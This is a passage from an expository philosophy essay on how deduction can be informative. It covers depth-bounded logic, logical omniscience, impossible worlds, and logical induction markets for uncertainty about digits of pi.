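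D'Agostino and Floridi show that an algorithm can decide whether an inference has depth 0 in time that grows with the square of n, where n is now the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. For depth k, they give a bound of order n^(2k+2). Every fixed depth is therefore tractable, but the bound rises quickly with depth. For n = 100, ignoring constant factors, it is 10^4 steps at depth 0, 10^8 at depth 1 and 10^12 at depth 2.

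| Depth | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴ | 0.00001 seconds |
| 1 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10¹² | about 17 minutes |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ | about 4 months |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |

These are worst cases, and a truth table may well be quicker for an inference this short. A hundred symbols might include 30 different atomic sentences, which need only about a billion rows. Limiting the depth becomes an advantage as inferences get longer. With 1,000 symbols and 300 atomic sentences, the table has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, while the bound for depth 2 is 10¹⁸ steps, or about 30 years.

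### Does depth measure what we learn?

If depth-0 inferences are uninformative, people should learn nothing from them. One of D’Agostino and Floridi's own examples makes this hard to believe. It has seven premises:

1. Not U, or S.
2. U.
3. If S, then R or not U.
4. Not both Q and R.
5. If P, then Q.
6. If not P, then T.
7. If T and R, then V.

The conclusion is V. Since U is true, "not U" is false, and the first premise gives S. S gives "R or not U", which gives R because U is true. Q and R are not both true, so Q is false, and therefore P is false too. That gives T, and T and R together give V. The full derivation takes eleven steps, none of which uses a supposition. Few people could see V just by looking at the seven premises.

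The authors reply that many problems of this kind look difficult but have an easy systematic solution. D'Agostino adds that, in his sense, we actually hold a piece of information if we have a feasible procedure for obtaining it. He says that nearly everybody learns the basic inferences when they learn the logical words, and cites more than 15 years of teaching first-year students. That is some evidence that the single steps are easy. But a chain of a million such steps also has depth 0, and a person taking one step a second would need more than eleven days to follow it. Similarly, a player given a long sudoku that she could solve entirely in ink, but only ten seconds to name the digit, should still refuse the bet. Whether she should accept depends on how long she needs, and depth is only one of the things that affect that.

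The theory also has a problem in the other direction, because some trivial inferences, such as "P or Q, so Q or P", have depth 1. We can't use the rules to break down the premise without further information, or to build the conclusion without having P alone or Q alone. So we have to suppose P and then suppose that P is false, just as we did with the parcel. The theory therefore counts swapping the two halves of a disjunction as informative, even though it counts the eleven-step derivation of V as uninformative.

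A defender could treat "P or Q" and "Q or P" as the same sentence. D'Agostino and Floridi suggest a similar repair for "P or P, so P", which their rules also fail to prove. They would either replace "P or P" with P at the start or add a special rule. These repairs are harmless, but they make depth 0 depend partly on our choices about notation. Solares-Rojas reports a related result from the 2024 book. In classical logic, a few logical words can define all the others, but no set of words does this at depth 0, so different choices of basic vocabulary give different depth-0 logics.

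D'Agostino and Floridi also consider a more generous test: add the denial of the conclusion to the premises and see whether the depth-0 rules produce a contradiction. The parcel inference passes. If R is false, then P and Q are both false, which contradicts "P or Q". Swapping the halves of a disjunction passes too. But inferences that pass this test can't always be chained together. Suppose we also have the premises "S or T", "if S then V" and "if T then V". Then R passes, and once we add R to the premises, "R and V" passes as well. Yet "R and V" does not pass without R as a premise, because we can't tell from its denial which of R and V is false. D'Agostino and Floridi want inferences to chain, so they keep the stricter definition.

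It is unclear how much the complexity results contribute to the argument. They concern how the work grows over an infinite class of inferences, and don't show whether any particular inference is hard. Inferences of any fixed depth are tractable, so if we hold all the information we have a feasible procedure for obtaining, someone who knows the premises about the parcel already holds the conclusion. D'Agostino allows that the information real agents hold depends on their resources for reasoning, but then the parcel inference is informative only for someone who cannot manage one supposition. To say that it is informative in itself, we have to argue that supposing P takes us beyond the premises, and that doesn't depend on whether the complexity classes P and NP are equal. If someone found a fast, practical algorithm for testing every propositional inference, each inference would have the same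 depth as before, but there would be much less reason to think that depth had anything to do with information.

### From a ranking to a quantity

Depth ranks inferences but doesn't measure how many bits a conclusion adds. In D'Agostino's version of the theory, the information in a sentence is the set of sentences that follow from it by the depth-0 rules. A conclusion is uninformative if its set lies inside the set for the premises. We can't turn this into a number just by counting members, because the rules for building sentences make every nonempty set infinite. D'Agostino ended the 2013 paper by saying that a quantitative theory still had to be developed.

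The ranking also comes in two versions. In what Solares-Rojas calls the strong version, we can finish with one supposition before making another, but in the weak version we can't. For the earlier inference to "R and V", the strong version lets us prove R by one pair of suppositions, drop them, and prove V by another pair, so the depth is 1. In the weak version, the first pair stays open until we reach the final conclusion, so the depth is 2.

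*A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) comes closest to supplying numbers. It replaces probabilities with degrees of belief for a reasoner who can use only k layers of supposition, and these approach ordinary probabilities as k increases. For such a reasoner, the degree of belief in "A or B" can differ from the sum of the degrees for A and for B, even if A and B are incompatible. We could convert these degrees into bits by taking logarithms, as Bar-Hillel and Carnap did with probabilities, but it is not obvious that the results would add up as we expect information to. Dalal's *Formalising Propositional Information via Implication Hypergraphs* (2025) instead measures a proposition mainly by how far it implies other propositions.

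*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) uses "depth" differently, to mean the length of the longest chain of steps leading to a conclusion. An available premise scores 0, and any other sentence scores one more than the highest-scoring sentence from which we directly infer it. On this measure, V scores 10 in the example with seven premises. (One of the eleven steps, the inference that "Q and R" is false, is not part of the longest chain.) This fits the feeling that the derivation tells us something. But the score depends on what the proof system counts as one step, so it would be lower if we could infer S directly from U and "not U, or S". The measure is also open to the complaint about irrelevant steps that critics made against Hintikka, unless we fix the proof in advance, as this paper does.

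Perhaps depth is better understood as a measure of difficulty. *Tractable Depth-Bounded Approximations to FDE*, which extends the theory to a many-valued logic, suggests that an inference gets harder for computers and people the more often it needs virtual information. Psychologists could test this, but they would have to control for the derivation's length, since hardly anyone will find "P or Q, so Q or P" harder than the derivation of V. According to the programme of LUCI Lab's February 2026 workshop, *Logic and Bounded Rationality*, the research group behind much of this work is running a theoretical and experimental project on the resources that reasoning requires.

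### Adding "every" and "some"

The original theory covers only propositional logic. *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2021) extends it to first-order logic using some of Hintikka's ideas. A proof can now go beyond its premises through a supposition, as with the parcel, or through a new individual, like Cleo in the argument about admirers. The result is a hierarchy of decidable approximations to first-order logic. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) adds an account of what "every" and "some" mean in terms of the information we hold.

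We can find a sufficient depth for any valid propositional inference by counting its atomic sentences. No algorithm can find a sufficient depth for every valid first-order inference, because such an algorithm would give us a test for validity, and first-order logic as a whole is undecidable.

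## How can a reasoner know the premises and be unsure of the conclusion?

Hintikka's measures, like D'Agostino and Floridi's, apply to sentences and inferences, but we can also approach the puzzle by considering the people who make the inferences. A student can know all the premises of an argument and still be unsure of its conclusion. Yet this is impossible according to a widely used theory of knowledge, which Hintikka himself set out in 1962.

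On this theory, a person knows P if P is true in every possible world compatible with what they know. When Ann learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she rules out the worlds in which the capital is Sydney. Now suppose that Ann knows P and that Q follows from P.

1. P is true in every world compatible with what Ann knows.
2. Q is true in every possible world in which P is true.
3. So Q is true in every world compatible with what Ann knows.
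4. So Ann knows Q.

If there are several premises, we can join them with "and" and call the result P. Tautologies are true in every world, so Ann knows them all too. Philosophers call this idealisation, in which the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows, logical omniscience. If people were logically omniscient, anyone who knew the standard axioms of mathematics in 1950 would have known Fermat's Last Theorem.

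The derivation assumes that every world compatible with Ann's knowledge is logically possible, and the scandal of deduction depends on the same assumption. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure gives a conclusion 0 bits because the premises already exclude every possible world that the conclusion excludes. Under the assumption, Ann can't know the premises and be unsure of the conclusion, for the same reason.

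Degrees of belief have the same problem. By the axioms of probability, every tautology has probability 1. And if A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, and perhaps in some where A is false, so Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A). A conclusion is therefore never less probable than a premise that entails it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a reasoner who follows probability theory perfectly must be at least as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

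A standard argument for calling anyone who breaks these axioms irrational is that they would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. Suppose the digit is 7, but Ben hasn't calculated it and gives 7 a probability of 1/10. He should be willing to sell a ticket for 11 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and he then loses 89 cents in every possible world. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to recognize this bet as a sure winner, and Ben doesn't know it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells.

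### Not knowing which proposition a sentence expresses

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts the derivation and explains the reasoner's uncertainty as ignorance about which proposition a sentence expresses. He identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. There is then only one necessary proposition, the one true in every world, and everybody knows it, but people may not know that a particular sentence expresses it.

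Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to test Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". It is a tautology, but she can reasonably be unsure of this until she has filled in all four rows. On Stalnaker's view, the information we get from a proof is about language. The student learns that the formula expresses the necessary proposition, and so rules out possible worlds where people use the symbols differently and the formula expresses something else.

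The trouble is that the student already knew what the symbols meant, including the truth table for "if", and could see how the formula was put together. These facts entail that the formula expresses the necessary proposition. If she knew every consequence of what she knew, she would have known that too.

Stalnaker replies that people keep their knowledge in separate compartments, and that deduction brings the contents together. People do sometimes think this way. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, reported that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. But the student has the truth table and the formula in front of her at the same time. On Stalnaker's account, she would also still know everything that follows from the contents of each compartment, yet a hard theorem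 can follow from a single premise.

### Impossible worlds

Another option is to admit logically impossible worlds. In *The Content of Deduction*, Jago takes the content of a deduction to be the set of worlds in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. A valid deduction has no content if every world is possible, but it may have some if impossible worlds are included. A person who follows a proof then rules out worlds that only seemed possible.

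Hintikka took this approach in 1975, using models that Rantala had developed. In these models, a world is like an urn from which we draw one individual for each nested quantifier. The contents of the urn stay the same between draws in a possible world, but can change in an impossible one. Suppose the urn contains Ann and Ben at first, Ben disappears before the second draw, and Ann admires only herself. "Somebody admires everybody" is true in this urn, because we can draw Ann first and she admires everybody left. "Everybody is admired by somebody" ought to follow, but it is false, because if we draw Ben first, nobody left admires him.

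Hintikka assumed that people who can reason correctly about d nested quantifiers rule out every urn that changes within the first d draws. Jago objects that some plainly informative proofs then count as uninformative. A mathematician who proves a theorem using at most d nested quantifiers must be able to reason correctly about d of them, so she had already ruled out every urn in which the theorem is false. By Hintikka's definition, she knew the theorem before she started the proof. Changing the urn also makes no difference to sentences without nested quantifiers, so purely propositional inferences are uninformative, as they were on Hintikka's measure of surface information. Jago had already argued in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) that neither of Hintikka's two responses to omniscience works.

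We could go to the other extreme and count any collection of sentences as a world, however absurd. "It is raining and windy" could then be true in a world where "it is raining" is false. This gets rid of omniscience, but now a person can know that it is raining and windy without knowing that it is raining. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, looks for worlds in between that are impossible but not obviously so. He proves that there are none, at least if every sentence is either true or false in every world.

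A long chain of conditionals shows why. Suppose p₁ is true, p₁₀₁ is false, and every conditional from "if p₁ then p₂" to "if p₁₀₀ then p₁₀₁" is true. This is impossible, but it takes 100 steps to derive the contradiction from p₁. If each sentence in between is also either true or false, then somewhere a true sentence comes just before a false one, even though the conditional linking them is true. Anybody can see in a single step that this is impossible. Bjerring shows that something similar happens in every impossible world. If a world obeyed the truth tables for "not" and "if" at every sentence, it would be a row of a truth table, and so it would be possible.

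Jago avoids this result by letting worlds leave sentences undecided, so a world can contain the two ends of the chain and the conditionals but nothing about the sentences in between. He ranks impossible worlds by the length of the shortest proof that refutes them. Worlds that we can refute in a step or two don't count as seeming possible, and worlds that need a very long refutation do. He thinks there is no sharp line between them, just as there is none between red and yellow in a long series of colour samples. A single step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" is therefore clearly uninformative, a long enough chain of such steps is clearly informative, and some chains in between are borderline.

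This seems to me the most natural account of how easy steps can add up to a surprising theorem. But undecided sentences cause a problem of their own. In some of Jago's worlds, "it is raining and windy" is true while "it is raining" is undecided. If knowledge is still truth in every world that one hasn't ruled out, a person could again know that it is raining and windy without knowing that it is raining. Jago points out that "it is raining" is never false in such a world, and that usually only one inference separates the world from another in which it is true. That is an improvement, but we expect a competent reasoner simply to know that it is raining. In *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, Panahy (2023) thinks that the definitions Jago later gave with Francesco Berto fail to capture what the two intended, though he finds their approach promising.

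### Knowledge out of reach

Perhaps Ann does have the information in the conclusion, but not in a form she can use. Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, asks why anybody runs a computation when the program and its input already imply the output. He answers that computing makes implicit knowledge explicit. For example, the expression "37 × 73" describes a number and gives a way to work it out, and multiplying produces the numeral 2701. He adds that much of the benefit may come from discarding information, as when a search of a large database returns the one record we need.

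Abramsky thinks it begs the question to say that the output is informative because it took work to get, since we first need to know what the work achieves. It is also hard to say which form of a number is the explicit one. For someone who wants prime factors, 2701 is the starting point and 37 × 73 is the answer. Abramsky considers whether the direction in which information increases depends on the user, and leaves open whether there is an objective notion of increase. Without one, this approach can't provide what Hintikka was looking for.

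Other theories limit which conclusions a reasoner can reach. In *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) limit how deeply one "knows" can be nested inside another. They apply this to a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, in which each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. An adult announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy themselves. If two children are muddy, each expects the other to answer at once if the other sees no muddy forehead. When neither answers, each infers that they are muddy too. With three, a child has to reason about what another child would conclude about a third. Arthaud and Rinard prove that if k children are muddy, a child needs a limit of at least k − 1 to solve the puzzle.

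However, even a child with a limit of 0 knows every tautology of propositional logic, because those formulas don't contain "knows". The theory limits only one source of difficulty, so reasoners are still omniscient about everything else. D'Agostino and Floridi's limit on suppositions suits propositional logic better, but it too is incomplete, because it doesn't limit the number of steps.

### A digit of pi

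So far, we have treated a reasoner as either knowing a conclusion or not, but a reasoner can also have a degree of belief in it. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth or falsity already follows, by logic or calculation, from what the reasoner knows.

Suppose Ben gives a probability of 1/10 to a digit of pi being 7 before he calculates it. If he finds that it is 7, he gains −log₂(1/10), or about 3.32 bits. If he learns only that it is not 7, he gains −log₂(9/10), or about 0.15 bits. A logically omniscient reasoner would already have given the true answer a probability of 1, and so would gain −log₂(1) = 0 bits in either case.

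Ben can also gain the information in stages. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers someone who knows only that a remote digit of pi is odd and considers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 equally likely. If Ben first learns that the digit is odd, he gains 1 bit, and then learning that it is 7 gives him the other 2.32 bits. The formula is the same as Bar-Hillel and Carnap's, but Ben's probabilities allow for outcomes that are in fact impossible.

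We still need to know whether Ben is entitled to those probabilities. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking took up the statistician L. J. Savage's complaint that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can obey probability theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's solution, as Pettigrew develops it, replaces logically possible worlds with personally possible ones, those the person has not yet ruled out. A set of bets then shows that someone is irrational only if it loses money in every personally possible world. Ben's bet doesn't, because he has not ruled out a world in which the digit is 3.

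Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". At first, the reasoner doesn't know how the sentences are related, so all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible for them.

| What the person has learned | Combinations left | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 8 | any values from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | Pr(C) is no lower than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no higher than their sum |
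| also, A and B are incompatible | 3 | Pr(C) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) |

The ordinary rules of probability come into force as the person learns more logic.

Learning of this kind can matter a great deal in science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein found that his equations for gravity gave the right amount. The observation was old, and an omniscient reasoner would already have known what the equations implied. Pettigrew follows the philosopher Daniel Garber in treating the fact that the equations entail this shift as the new evidence.

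Hacking's approach allows Ben to give 7 a probability of 1/10 but does not require it. If he has not ruled out any of the ten digits, he could just as well give 7 a probability of 0.99.

### Betting against a market

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) give a reason to prefer 1/10, at least for digits far enough along. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence, and a share in the sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems. Traders use the prices to decide what to buy and sell, but on day n they can compute for only a number of steps polynomial in n.

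Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem prover proves the equation, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, every new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the profits grow without limit while the possible losses never exceed a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. Prices satisfy their *logical induction criterion* if no trader with these limits on computation can exploit them.

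Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 together, because A or B must be true. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, the prices therefore give probabilities even to sentences that the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute, and are more than forecasts of what it will publish.

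The main theorem is that an algorithm can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. Roughly, for any single trader there are prices at which that trader wouldn't buy or sell. The algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adds more traders to it each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can't profit.

If prices satisfy the criterion, the price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has probability 1. The reasoner is therefore logically omniscient about theorems, but only in the limit.

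Suppose a fast procedure generates a list of theorems, one a day, whose proofs are too long for the theorem prover to keep up. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If no fast method can predict the late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. The 2017 version of the work lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have under logical uncertainty. The market is designed to have only two of them, that its prices are computable and that they are hard to exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the other ten follow.

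The criterion doesn't determine how much information a single proof provides. Suppose we take prices that satisfy the criterion and change one theorem's price from 10 cents to 90 on the day before its proof appears. The new prices also satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits from finitely many mistakes. But the proof now provides 0.15 bits of information instead of 3.32.

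MacFie gives a more general reason why we can't judge the answer to a single question on its own. The best answer to any one question is the truth, and a program could have that built in, so we can only compare methods over a whole class of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues also admit that their algorithm may take a very long time to reach good prices, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

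### Is this the psychological answer with numbers?

The 3.32 bits are a fact about Ben, as Hempel could say, because someone who had already calculated the digit would gain nothing. But ordinary information is relative in the same way. A weather forecast gives no information to someone who has already read it, and that doesn't make the information merely psychological. A better test for that is whether Ben's probabilities can be wrong in some way that doesn't just reflect his failure to be omniscient.

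One person's probabilities for a mathematical claim can be much better than another's even if neither has calculated the answer. One way to assess probabilities is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tenth of the late digits of pi are 7s. Without calculating any of them, someone who gives each digit a 1/10 probability of being 7 gets an average score of 0.09, while someone who gives each a probability of 1/2 gets 0.25.

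The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci doubts that norms for non-omniscient reasoners have any force. For any proposition, there might be somebody who has not yet ruled it out, so the norms seem to demand nothing. Pettigrew replies that each person may have some tautologies that they must be certain of, even though there is none that everybody must be certain of. For example, once the student with Peirce's law has completed the truth table, she has ruled out every case in which the law is false. If she still gives it a probability of 1/2, perhaps because she is tired, she is making a mistake that a psychologist could miss even after measuring her degree of belief perfectly.

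I think this is a good reply to Hempel, but the norms still depend on what a person has ruled out and how much computing they can do. Two reasonable people can therefore gain different amounts of information from the same proof, whereas Hintikka wanted a measure that is the same for everyone.

The norms also answer Savage's complaint. Pettigrew uses a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says roughly that we should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before we decide. If thinking took no time or effort, a reasoner would have no good reason to leave a relevant consequence unexamined, which is why omniscience looks like an ideal. Real reasoners have to weigh the benefit of thinking against the time and effort it takes. Suppose Ben can win $1 by correctly naming a particular digit of pi. A guess is worth 10 cents to him, because he has a one in ten chance of being right,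 and a calculation is worth $1. He should calculate if doing so costs him less than 90 cents, and if it costs more, it is rational for him not to know the digit.
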